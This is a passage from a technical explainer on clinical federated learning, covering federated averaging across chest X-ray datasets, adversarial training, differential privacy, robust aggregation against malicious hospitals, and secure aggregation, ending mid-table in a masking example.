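# Designing clinical AI for adversarial robustness, federated learning and privacy together

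## How hospitals train one model together, and what can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change in the model, called an update, to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates and sends back an improved copy. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google for mobile phones, where very many users each hold a little data. With hospitals, there are only a handful of participants, each with a large archive. Hospitals take part because one hospital may see too few patients with a given disease to train on, and because, as the European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025)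 points out, medical data fall under a special legal regime that makes pooling difficult.

Keeping patient records at each hospital protects privacy less than it seems to, because the updates a hospital sends are computed from its records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, states that the basic method has no formal privacy guarantee, because someone who knows the previous model and one participant's update can sometimes work out a training example. Federation also does nothing to make the finished model harder to fool or to stop a participant from sabotaging it. Engineers address these three problems with separate methods, which come from research communities that use different mathematics but, confusingly, some of the same terms.

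### One round of federated averaging

A classifier might read a chest X-ray and return a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. It has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together form a vector w. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's outputs are on labelled images. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and training repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

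In the laboratory study *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) trained such classifiers across five large collections of radiographs from Vietnam, the United States and Spain. Each collection can stand for one hospital, although the Vietnamese one pools radiographs from two.

A round begins when the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to all five. Hospital $k$ splits its images into small batches and, for each batch $b$, takes the step $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. After one or more passes through its archive it has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and returns it. The server then takes a weighted mean:

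$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training images at hospital $k$ and $n$ is the total. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. Because the weights $n_k/n$ sum to one, each hospital can instead send the difference $w_{t+1}^{k}-w_t$, and the server gets the same result by adding the weighted mean of the differences to $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues called the procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg.

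The image counts that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report give these weights:

| Collection | Training images | Weight | X-rays taken front to back | Images with pleural effusion | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 15,000 | 0.031 | 0% | 4.1% | Manual |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 86,524 | 0.177 | 40.0% | 11.9% | Software reading reports |
| CheXpert (US) | 128,356 | 0.263 | 84.5% | 41.3% | Software reading reports |
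| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 170,153 | 0.348 | 58.2% | 22.6% | Software reading reports |
| PadChest (Spain) | 88,480 | 0.181 | 17.1% | 6.3% | Part manual, part software |

Suppose the five updates for one parameter, in the table's order, are +0.04, +0.02, +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02. Their weighted mean is +0.013. MIMIC-CXR's negative value carries more than a third of the weight, while VinDr-CXR's large positive value has little effect on the mean.

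Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always work. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging them produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but a model with a lower loss on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones. This is why every hospital has to begin each round from the same $w_t$.

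The right-hand columns of the table illustrate heterogeneous data. Front-to-back X-rays are typically taken of patients lying in bed, too ill to stand, so CheXpert and VinDr-CXR differ both in their patients and in how the images were taken. Pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, is ten times as common in one as in the other. One dataset was labelled by radiologists and the other by a program that reads radiologists' reports, and the two methods produce different mistakes. McMahan and colleagues call data "non-IID", or heterogeneous, when the loss on one participant's records can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss on everyone's. Each hospital's local training then moves the model towards one that suits its own patients, and the average of five such models may not suit any of them.

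In practice, the damage differs from hospital to hospital. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues scored each model by AUROC, the probability (in percent) that it ranks an image with a finding above one without it. For the small Vietnamese collection, joining the federation raised the average score of one architecture from 88.7 to 94.4. The scores for the two largest collections barely changed, with CheXpert staying at 80.8 and MIMIC-CXR going from 82.8 to 82.7. The large sites did benefit in another way, because models trained across several sites did better on images from a site that had taken no part. Still, the hospitals with the most data have the least to gain on their own images, and any protection that lowers accuracy may leave them worse off than if they had trained alone.

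### Altered inputs and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. On an X-ray, the change can be too faint to see. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) suggest that one motive could be to get a false claim paid, by submitting a scan that falsely shows a tumour to an insurer whose software approves claims. They also point out that a participating hospital is well placed to make such images, because it receives the shared model in every round and can compute gradients on it as often as it likes.

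The standard defence goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the problem as a contest:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell(w;\,x+r,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $r$ is an alteration to the image. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every alteration an attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. The attacker looks for the alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ that does the most harm (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep even that harm small (the outer minimum).

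Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it in small steps:

$$x^{s+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{s}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(w;x^{s},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient is now taken with respect to the image, while the parameters stay fixed. For example, a pixel might have grey level 120 out of 255, with a limit of 8 levels and a step $\alpha$ of 2. If brightening the pixel would raise the loss, the sign of the gradient is positive and the pixel goes to 122. Three more steps in the same direction take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, which is outside the limit, so the projection $\Pi$ puts it back at 128. Each step changes every pixel in this way at once. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) used this limit and step size, with ten steps, on small colour photographs.

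Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch against the current parameters, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Ten PGD steps require ten extra gradient computations, so a hospital does about eleven times the work per batch. In a federation, each hospital does this work locally, and the server's averaging formula doesn't change.

The guarantee assumes that real attackers keep within $\mathcal{S}$ and that PGD finds alterations about as harmful as any in that set. The first assumption can fail because a limit on each pixel doesn't cover rotated or cropped images. Mądry and colleagues had experimental evidence for the second, but no proof. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist altered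 images than to classify clean ones. In a federation, a larger network means larger updates to send and, as the arithmetic below shows, more parameters to cover with noise.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a released result can depend on any one record. The definition concerns a randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$, such as training with added noise, and two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in a single entry. As Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state it, $\mathcal{M}$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs

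$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d')\in O]+\delta$$

The privacy budget, epsilon, caps the ratio between the two probabilities. With an epsilon of 0.1, the presence of one record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. With an epsilon of 1, the maximum factor is 2.7, and with an epsilon of 8 it is nearly 3,000. The small number δ allows for a failure of the cap. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records, which is about two in a million for the 488,513 training images in the table.

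How small epsilon should be is unsettled. In a 2023 draft of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (final version by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute, NIST, put the consensus for strong protection at 1 or less. It noted that many deployments use values up to 20, and warned that the upper end of that range does not always give meaningful privacy. NIST also made clear that differential privacy, at any epsilon, does not prevent inferences from true patterns in the population. If a model learns such a pattern, anyone can apply it to a patient whose record was never in the training set.

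To train a neural network under this definition, Abadi and colleagues changed the ordinary training step in two places, and the result is DP-SGD. For each record $i$ in a batch of $B$, compute the gradient $g_i$, clip it, add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert_2/C\right)},\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

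Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged. One record can then move the sum by at most $C$, however unusual the patient. The noise added to each parameter has standard deviation $\sigma C$, proportional to that maximum, so it masks the presence of any one record. Clipping has to happen record by record, before averaging, but deep-learning software normally computes only the batch's average gradient. *How to DP-fy ML (2023)*, a practitioners' guide, identifies computing the separate gradients as the slowest part of the method.

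Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting method adds up the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gave an epsilon of 9.34, and their own accounting gave 1.26 for the same noise because its proof is tighter. A reported epsilon is therefore an upper bound on the leak, and two hospitals using different accounting methods can report different figures for the same training run.

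Adding noise to protect privacy usually makes a model less accurate. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images (2026)* added normally distributed noise to the parameters that participants sent, on two medical image datasets, and found that performance almost always fell, typically by more as the protection grew stronger. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning (2025)*, a survey, reports that DP-SGD can also amplify existing biases. Clipping may be one reason, because it shrinks the longest gradients, which often come from the records the model handles worst.

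### Whose record, and who adds the noise

The protection an epsilon guarantees depends on what counts as a record. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments, a record was one image with its label, but patients often have several images. ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 images of 30,805 people, an average of 3.6 each. For someone with ten images, an image-level epsilon of 1 guarantees only a patient-level epsilon of 10, with a larger δ. Patient-level protection requires the hospital to clip the combined contribution of each patient's images.

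Hospital-level protection goes further and hides whether a whole institution took part. It clips each hospital's entire update to length $C$ and adds enough noise to mask all of it. With five participants, this is nearly hopeless for a large network. In a model with a million parameters, noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each parameter has a total length of about $1{,}000\,\sigma C$. Averaging over five hospitals reduces that to $200\,\sigma C$, while the true average update is no longer than $C$. In record-level DP-SGD with batches of 1,000, averaging reduces the same noise to about $\sigma C$. Phone companies can offer participant-level guarantees because they average over thousands of participants.

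Small hospitals fare worse at the record level too. In Abadi and colleagues' theorem, epsilon is proportional to the sampled fraction of the data and to the square root of the number of steps. The Vietnamese collection, which gained the most from joining, would therefore have roughly 3.4 times the epsilon of MIMIC-CXR if both used the same noise, batch size and number of passes over their data.

Where the noise is added matters as much as how much is added. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy (2025)* distinguishes central, local and distributed arrangements by whom the participants trust. In the central arrangement, a trusted server collects exact updates and adds noise once, which NIST explains allows the smallest possible amount. If the hospitals do not trust the server, each can add the full noise to its own update before sending it. With five hospitals adding noise independently,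 the sum of their updates has √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise as in the central arrangement. The blog *Ted is writing things* observes that practical local systems often compensate with a high epsilon, which gives up part of the privacy the arrangement was meant to provide.

The distributed arrangement is a compromise in which each of the five hospitals adds noise with 1/√5 of the full standard deviation. That is too little to protect its update on its own, but cryptography ensures that the server sees only the sum of the updates, which carries the full noise. The protection depends on the hospitals not colluding, because four of them could subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, leaving the fifth hospital's update covered only by its own small share of the noise.

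### Secure aggregation and robust aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method in which hospitals typically disguise their updates with random masks that cancel when the server adds them up, so the server learns only the sum. That sum is exact, and the method does not limit what can be inferred from it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes how a result is computed from what the result reveals, and secure aggregation addresses only the first. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likewise warns that a model can give away information to people who query it even if its training kept all data confidential.

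Robust aggregation replaces the weighted mean with a rule that a few bad updates cannot dominate. If the fifth hospital in the earlier example sends −1.00 instead of +0.02, the weighted mean falls from +0.013 to −0.17, but the median stays at +0.02. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, also common, keeps the whole update that is closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the others. Bulyan uses Krum to select several updates and then trims their values. All these rules assume that the honest majority send similar updates, so they can fail to distinguish sabotage from differences in hospitals' data. In the example, the median also ignores MIMIC-CXR's honest −0.01, which comes from intensive-care patients and from more than a third of the images.

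### Four threats and two kinds of robustness

| Threat | What the attacker does | What addresses it | What does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious server | Follows the protocol, but studies each hospital's update to reconstruct records (gradient inversion) | Secure aggregation; noise that the hospital adds before sending | Noise that the server adds afterwards; robust aggregation; adversarial training |
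| A malicious hospital during training | Corrupts its records or its updates (poisoning) | Robust aggregation, up to a limited number of attackers | Secure aggregation; privacy noise on its own; adversarial training |
| Someone altering inputs after deployment | Changes an image slightly so that the model misreads it | Adversarial training | Secure aggregation; robust aggregation |
| Someone probing the released model | Queries it or inspects its parameters to learn whose records it saw (membership inference) | Differential privacy | Keeping records on site; secure aggregation; robust aggregation |

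Clipping limits the length of a malicious update, but combining it with privacy noise (second row) did not improve accuracy under attack in one small simulation. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulated 20 institutions on synthetic data, with five sending reversed and doubled updates. Accuracy was 84.1% without the attack, 67.7% with it, and 66.3% when the participants also clipped their updates and added noise. The simulation tested only this one, mild attack.

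The first row assumes that the server follows the rules. A server that breaks them can send out an altered model or miscount the updates, so the hospitals need a way to check its work.

The literature uses "robustness" for defences against the problems in both row two and row three, which causes persistent confusion. Mądry and colleagues use the word for resistance to altered inputs, while Nayak uses it for resistance to malicious or faulty participants, whom computer scientists call Byzantine. A federation can have one kind and entirely lack the other. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a handwriting classifier by ordinary federated averaging, with every participant honest, it read 82.6% of clean images correctly and 0% of the PGD-altered ones. A model with excellent resistance to altered images is still an average of whatever the hospitals sent, so a bad participant can still corrupt it.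 The term *robust accuracy* refers to altered inputs and *robust aggregation* to bad participants, and a vendor who promises a "robust federated model" should have to say which one it provides.

### Why the choices interact

A hospital group cannot choose a defence against each threat separately, because the defences act on the same gradients and updates. Adversarial training changes the gradients from which a hospital builds its update. Differential privacy clips and adds noise to those gradients or to the finished update. Secure aggregation hides the update that robust aggregation has to inspect.

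The last two conflict, since a server that sees only a sum cannot take a median. Noise also makes false updates harder to detect. In the running example, the honest values lay between −0.01 and +0.04, so a false value of −0.10 would have stood out. It no longer does once every hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Nayak describes the interference as mutual, because noise disturbs the statistics the filter uses to recognise bad updates, and the filter changes how far one participant can move the result, which determines how much noise is needed. Whether the filter affects the noise in this way depends on who adds it. If the hospitals add enough noise themselves, their privacy guarantee holds whatever the server does to the updates afterwards, but if the server adds noise after filtering, someone first has to work out the filter's sensitivity.

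Adversarial training affects both gradient clipping and outlier filtering. It raises the loss on each record, which usually lengthens the gradients, so a clipping threshold chosen for ordinary training will remove more of each gradient. Adversarial training also takes eleven times the computation, so some hospitals may skip it. The rest will then send different updates, which an outlier filter may reject.

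## Proofs about combining privacy with resistance to malicious hospitals

Privacy noise hides the outliers that robust aggregation is used to detect, and computer scientists have tried to prove how much error this conflict causes. A proof can cover every possible attack, and sometimes every possible algorithm, which no experiment can do. But it holds only under its assumptions, and it usually gives the error only up to an unknown constant factor. Such theorems are more useful for showing how error changes with a federation's privacy budget, size or model than for predicting the accuracy of a particular X-ray classifier.

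In the formulas, $n$ is now the number of hospitals, $f$ is the largest number that may be malicious, $d$ is the number of model parameters and $m$ is the number of records at each hospital. The server is not told which hospitals are malicious, and $f$ has to be below $n/2$ because a malicious majority could be mistaken for the honest hospitals.

### How noise defeats the standard filters

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, ran the two standard methods one after the other. Each honest hospital computes a gradient on a batch of $b$ records, adds random noise and sends the result to a server, which combines the noisy gradients with a rule such as Krum or the median. The usual proof that such a rule works assumes that the honest gradients are similar, meaning that their standard deviation divided by the length of their mean stays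 below a constant $k$ that depends on the rule, $n$ and $f$.

Privacy noise affects every parameter, so its total variance grows with $d$, while the true gradient can be no longer than some maximum length. It follows that the condition can hold only if

$$b\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{8\,d\,\log(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon\,k}$$

ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.6 million parameters. Of the rules that Guerraoui and colleagues compared, the one that tolerates the most spread averages the $n-f$ gradients closest together. Its $k$ is about 1.4 when one hospital in five is malicious. Training ResNet-50 with this rule, an ε of 1 per training step and a δ of one in a million would require about 38,000 images in each batch, but the Vietnamese collection has only 15,000. For Krum, Bulyan and the median, the necessary batch size grows with $\sqrt{nd}$. A federation that keeps its batches small has to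 assume that almost every hospital is honest.

Guerraoui and colleagues saw the conflict even in a model with only 69 parameters. Eleven participants, five of them malicious, trained it to detect phishing. With batches of 50, training withstood either the privacy noise or the attack alone, but the filter gave noticeably weaker protection when both were present. With batches of 500, training withstood both together. They concluded that the two defences work against each other in practice, but did not claim that combining them is strictly impossible.

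The theorem's similarity condition is sufficient for a filter to work, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, so a filter that fails it may still work. The theorem's epsilon covers only a single training step.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

The same research group, at EPFL in Lausanne, then asked what the best possible algorithm could achieve. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the hospitals do not trust the server, so everything a hospital sends must already be differentially private. The proof concerns mean estimation, in which the server estimates the average of vectors that the hospitals hold, as it does with gradients in every round of federated training.

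A later position paper, *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, gives the result in a simplified form. If a share $\eta=f/n$ of the hospitals is malicious, the expected squared error is at least of the order of

$$\underbrace{\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{joint cost}}+\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n}}_{\text{privacy cost}}+\underbrace{\eta\,G^2}_{\text{heterogeneity cost}}$$

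where $G^2$ is the variance between the honest hospitals' values.

Privacy adds error even when every hospital is honest. Each hospital adds noise with a variance of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to each of $d$ parameters, and averaging over $n$ hospitals reduces the total error to about $d/(\varepsilon^2 n)$. To show that no algorithm can avoid this error, Allouah and colleagues give an arbitrary algorithm $n$ copies of one dataset. The algorithm then queries the same records $n$ times, which raises its epsilon by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. Substituting this larger epsilon into the known minimum error for a private computation on a single dataset also gives $d/(\varepsilon^2 n)$.

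The *heterogeneity cost* exists even without privacy protection. Suppose nine hospitals report 0 and a tenth reports 10. If the tenth is malicious, the honest average is 0. If the tenth is honest and one of the zeros is malicious, the honest average is 10/9, or about 1.1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.55 in one of them. The more the honest hospitals differ, the further an attacker can pull the average while looking like an unusual but honest hospital.

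The *joint cost* arises because noise helps hide attackers in the same way. For this part of the proof, Allouah and colleagues reduce the problem to one parameter and place one real dataset among $n-1$ invented ones, $f$ containing only −1 and the rest only +1. Any group of $n-f$ hospitals could be the honest ones, so the algorithm's answer has to be close to the average of every such group. An answer too close to all of these averages would reveal the mean of the real dataset more precisely than differential privacy allows.

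### What counts as a record changes the bound

The simplified formula leaves out the number of records. Allouah and colleagues originally protected each record at a hospital separately, and their bound is

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n\,m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

One record among $m$ can move a hospital's average by only about $1/m$, so the hospital needs much less noise to hide that record. The simplified version assumes each hospital has one record or, equivalently, treats all of a hospital's data as one record.

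For five hospitals with 15,000 images each, a million parameters and an epsilon of 1, the error due to privacy is about 0.0009 if the hospitals protect single images and 200,000 if each protects its whole archive. By comparison, the proof scales the data so that an algorithm that ignores them and always answers zero has an error of at most 1. Without a trusted server, then, five hospitals training a model of this size can hope to protect individual records but not a whole hospital's participation.

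In both forms, the extra error from combining the two protections, divided by the error from privacy alone, is $f/d$. The paper's first version, which appeared in February 2023 as *Distributed Learning with Curious and Adversarial Machines*, called this extra error "marginal" for this reason. The revised abstract of May 2023 drops the remark, but the formula still supports it. With one malicious hospital and a million parameters, the extra error is a millionth of the error from privacy. The 2021 result was pessimistic largely because of the filters it examined. In principle, a federation that can tolerate local noise can add resistance to malicious hospitals with little more error than heterogeneity causes.

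### Cutting epsilon from 4 to 1

The joint term and the privacy term both contain $1/\varepsilon^2$, so lowering epsilon from 4 to 1 multiplies each of them by 16. To keep the joint term unchanged, a federation would have to assume that the share of malicious hospitals is 16 times smaller. That share was below 50% to begin with, so it would now have to be below about 3.1%. One malicious hospital in ten exceeds that limit, and a federation needs at least 33 hospitals for a single malicious one to fit under it.

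A federation that protects single records will rarely need this adjustment. With 15,000 records per hospital and an epsilon of 1, the joint error term is the malicious share divided by 225 million, which is far smaller than the heterogeneity term unless the hospitals' data are almost identical. The heterogeneity term does not depend on epsilon. The 16-fold rise in the privacy term matters much more. Offsetting it takes four times as many records at every hospital or 16 times as many hospitals.

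The lower bound does not strictly apply to this example, because the part of its proof that deals with privacy assumes that epsilon is at most $1/(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)})$, which is about 0.018 for ten hospitals with 15,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof technique removes this restriction but gives a slightly weaker bound. They also designed an algorithm whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. Its guarantee holds for any epsilon up to $\log(1/\delta)$, or about 14 when δ is one in a million. The 16-fold figure therefore describes how much the best known guarantee worsens when epsilon falls from 4 to 1.

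### Filters that reach the bound

The matching algorithm needs a filter that still works when noise is added to a million parameters. The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on the variance of the honest updates summed over all $d$ parameters, and privacy noise makes that sum grow with $d$. Allouah and colleagues instead look at the variance in the direction in which the updates differ most. Privacy noise is equally strong in every direction, so only a small part of its total variance falls in any one of them.

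The filter, SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), computes this worst-direction variance for every group of $n-f$ hospitals and averages the group with the smallest variance. Its running time is of order $\binom{n}{f}d^3$. The number of groups grows from five, with five hospitals and one attacker, to about 17 trillion, with 100 hospitals and ten attackers.

CAF, from Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, avoids the search:

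1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. Reduce each update's weight according to its squared distance from the mean in that direction. The most distant update drops to zero.
4. Repeat until the weights add up to less than $n-2f$, then return whichever mean had the smallest worst-direction variance.

This takes at most $2f$ rounds and time of order $f(nd^2+d^3)$. A faster variant, used in the same paper's experiments, approximates the direction and takes time of order $fnd\log d$. The position paper calls the cubic dependence on $d$ a bottleneck for modern networks. It need not be a bottleneck with only a few hospitals, because the largest eigenvalue of a huge covariance matrix built from five updates can be computed from the five-by-five matrix of their inner products.

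Small federations have a different problem, which is that the guarantee itself is weak. CAF promises that the squared distance between its output and the honest mean is at most κ times the honest updates' worst-direction variance, where

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$$

κ is about 0.35 with five attackers among 100 hospitals, 2.7 with one among five, and 36 with two among five. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may do less harm, but the theorem gives little assurance to a group of five hospitals.

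### Shared secrets, trusted servers and weaker assumptions

Much of the accuracy lost to privacy comes from assuming that a hospital can trust nobody. CafCor, the training method that Allouah and colleagues built around CAF, relaxes this assumption slightly. Before training, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random seed. In every round, both generate the same noise from the seed, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Each hospital also adds a little independent noise. The updates the server sees are noisy enough to protect each hospital but still clear enough for CAF to filter, and most of the noise cancels in the average. Secure aggregation would show the server only the sum of the updates, so CAF could not filter individual ones.

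CafCor protects a hospital's whole dataset, even if the malicious hospitals give the server their seeds. Its error is of order $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, compared with $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ when nobody shares secrets. The improvement is a factor of $n/(f+1)$, or about 17 for 100 hospitals with five attackers but only 2.5 for five hospitals with one. In tests with 100 participants on small images of digits and clothing, CafCor with five attackers matched the accuracy of attack-free training with a trusted server, at 83% on the digits and 72% on the clothing. The epsilons in those tests were between 26 and 40. An epsilon of 26 means one participant's data can make an outcome about 200 billion times more likely, so the tests are weak evidence of how CafCor performs at a meaningful privacy level.

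Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, go further and trust the server completely. They argue that in regulated fields such as healthcare the server is a legally accountable intermediary, and that the people to guard against are other participants and outsiders who study the model. Their November 2026 paper proves that any method that hides a whole hospital's participation leaves a squared gradient (zero at the best model) of at least the order of

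$$\frac{f}{n}G^2+\left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

The number of records does not appear because, in the worst case, all of a hospital's records are identical. If $f$ of the $n$ hospitals are malicious, they raise the privacy cost by a fraction $f/n$, which is 20% when one in five hospitals is malicious.

Their algorithm, ByzULDP, nearly attains the bound for simple (strongly convex) losses using the trimmed mean, which is much faster to compute than CAF. The server adds noise after filtering, and the amount of noise depends on how far one honest hospital can move the result. With five hospitals and one value trimmed at each end, three values remain, and one hospital can move their mean by up to a third of its own change, compared with a fifth for the plain mean. ByzULDP reduces this influence by blending each new update with the previous round's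 published result, which is already private. If it didn't, the theoretical error from noise would grow without limit as training continued.

Trusting the server does not make hospital-level privacy workable for five hospitals. With one attacker and an epsilon of 1, and leaving out constants and the logarithm, the privacy term exceeds $G^2$ once the model has 14 parameters. The theorem is mainly about large federations. Its conditions allow a δ of one in a million only with at least 20 honest hospitals, though Xiang and colleagues note that a looser bound holds more widely. They tested ByzULDP with 1,000 participants.

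The proofs for SMEA, CafCor and ByzULDP all assume that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, which is false even for simple quadratic losses. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, March 2026) removes this assumption with an algorithm called Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each hospital keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and sends only the clipped, noisy difference between the new gradient and that estimate. The differences shrink as the estimate improves, so clipping causes less lasting error. The proof also covers the non-convex losses of neural networks, and it holds with high probability for a single training run, whereas most earlier proofs describe an average over many runs.

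In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Islamov and colleagues call their analysis "essentially tight", but in it the extra error from combining privacy with resistance to malicious hospitals grows with the size of the model, unlike the corresponding term in the 2023 lower bound. They list closing the remaining gaps to the known lower bounds as future work.

| Algorithm | Whom the hospitals trust | What the guarantee protects | Joint cost as a multiple of the privacy cost |
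|---|---|---|---|
| Matching algorithm with SMEA (2023) | Nobody | One record | $f/d$ |
| CafCor (2025) | Each other, in pairs | A whole hospital | $f$ |
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M (March 2026) | Nobody | One record | about $\sqrt f$ |
| ByzULDP (November 2026) | The server | A whole hospital | $f/n$ |

The multiples leave out constants, and a small multiple of a large privacy cost can still be a large error.

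*FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025; first circulated as "Beyond Trade-offs") adds a third aim, sending less data. Each hospital adds noise to its update, then multiplies it by a random matrix that shrinks it from $d$ numbers to a much smaller $k$ while roughly preserving the distances between updates. Because filters such as Krum rely on those distances, the server can filter the compressed updates and expand only the result.

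Despite the original title, Xia and colleagues' theorem contains a trade-off among all three aims. Tenfold compression allows an expected squared error of at least ten times the squared length of the update, although the errors are random and tend to cancel over many rounds. They ran tests on small colour photographs with 15 participants, three of them malicious. With Krum used against an attack that swapped labels, increasing compression from tenfold to fiftyfold lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.3%. In a test on pictures of clothing with an epsilon of 4.5, the same attack reduced accuracy to about 60%, from 75.8% for the baseline.

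### What the theorems leave out

These results assume that hospitals are more alike than they really are. The algorithms weight all hospitals equally, and the 2023 bound also assumes that they have equal numbers of records. In the running example, MIMIC-CXR has 11 times as many images as the Vietnamese collection. If both hospitals added their own noise for the same record-level epsilon, the variance of the Vietnamese hospital's noise would be about 129 times larger, and a filter for unusual updates could easily discard those from an honest small hospital.

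The algorithms also require each hospital to send a gradient after every local step, whereas federated averaging lets hospitals train for a whole pass or more over their data before reporting. Xiang and colleagues leave this longer local training to future work. All the filters need an upper limit on the number of malicious hospitals, which someone has to guess. The error in the theorems is an average over the honest hospitals' training data, so it could be small even if the model performs badly for one hospital, one group of patients or patients it has never seen. Experiments are needed to measure how noise and filtering affect accuracy on clinical images.

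The largest omission from these proofs is inputs altered after deployment. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm robust if its model's average loss on the honest hospitals' unaltered records is close to the lowest possible. An algorithm could satisfy this definition perfectly and still produce the same model that the honest hospitals would have trained by ordinary federated averaging. In the handwriting experiment by Zizzo and colleagues, a model trained by ordinary federated averaging classified none of the PGD-altered images correctly.

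None of these papers proves a bound that covers privacy, malicious hospitals and altered inputs together. Putting the adversarial loss, which is the loss after the worst permitted alteration, into their theorems would preserve the privacy guarantee but not the accuracy guarantee. Privacy would still hold because a hospital can make each altered image from one record and the current model, then clip the gradient as before. The accuracy proofs, however, require the gradient to change gradually as the parameters change, and it can jump when the most harmful alteration switches abruptly from one pattern to another.

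## Protocols that hide each hospital's update and still check it

Ordinary secure aggregation rules out filters such as the median, Krum and CAF, because the server never sees the individual updates these filters compare. Since about 2020, cryptographers have designed protocols that do some of the filtering on hidden updates. The protocols differ in whom the hospitals must trust, which rule they enforce and how much computing they need.

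### Masks that cancel

In the usual form of secure aggregation, which Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022), in *zPROBE*, take as their starting point, each pair of hospitals $i$ and $j$ agrees on a secret random number $m_{ij}$ for every parameter. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so hospital $i$ sends

$$v_i = u_i+\sum_{j>i}m_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}m_{ij}$$

where $u_i$ is its real update. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, here at 1,000, so that a masked number gives no hint of the size of the real one. Suppose three hospitals have updates of +0.04, +0.02 and +0.03 for one parameter, which they write in hundredths, and share the masks $m_{12}=570$, $m_{13}=310$ and $m_{23}=850$.

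| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +570 + 310 | 884 |
| 2 | 2 | −570 + 850 | 282 |
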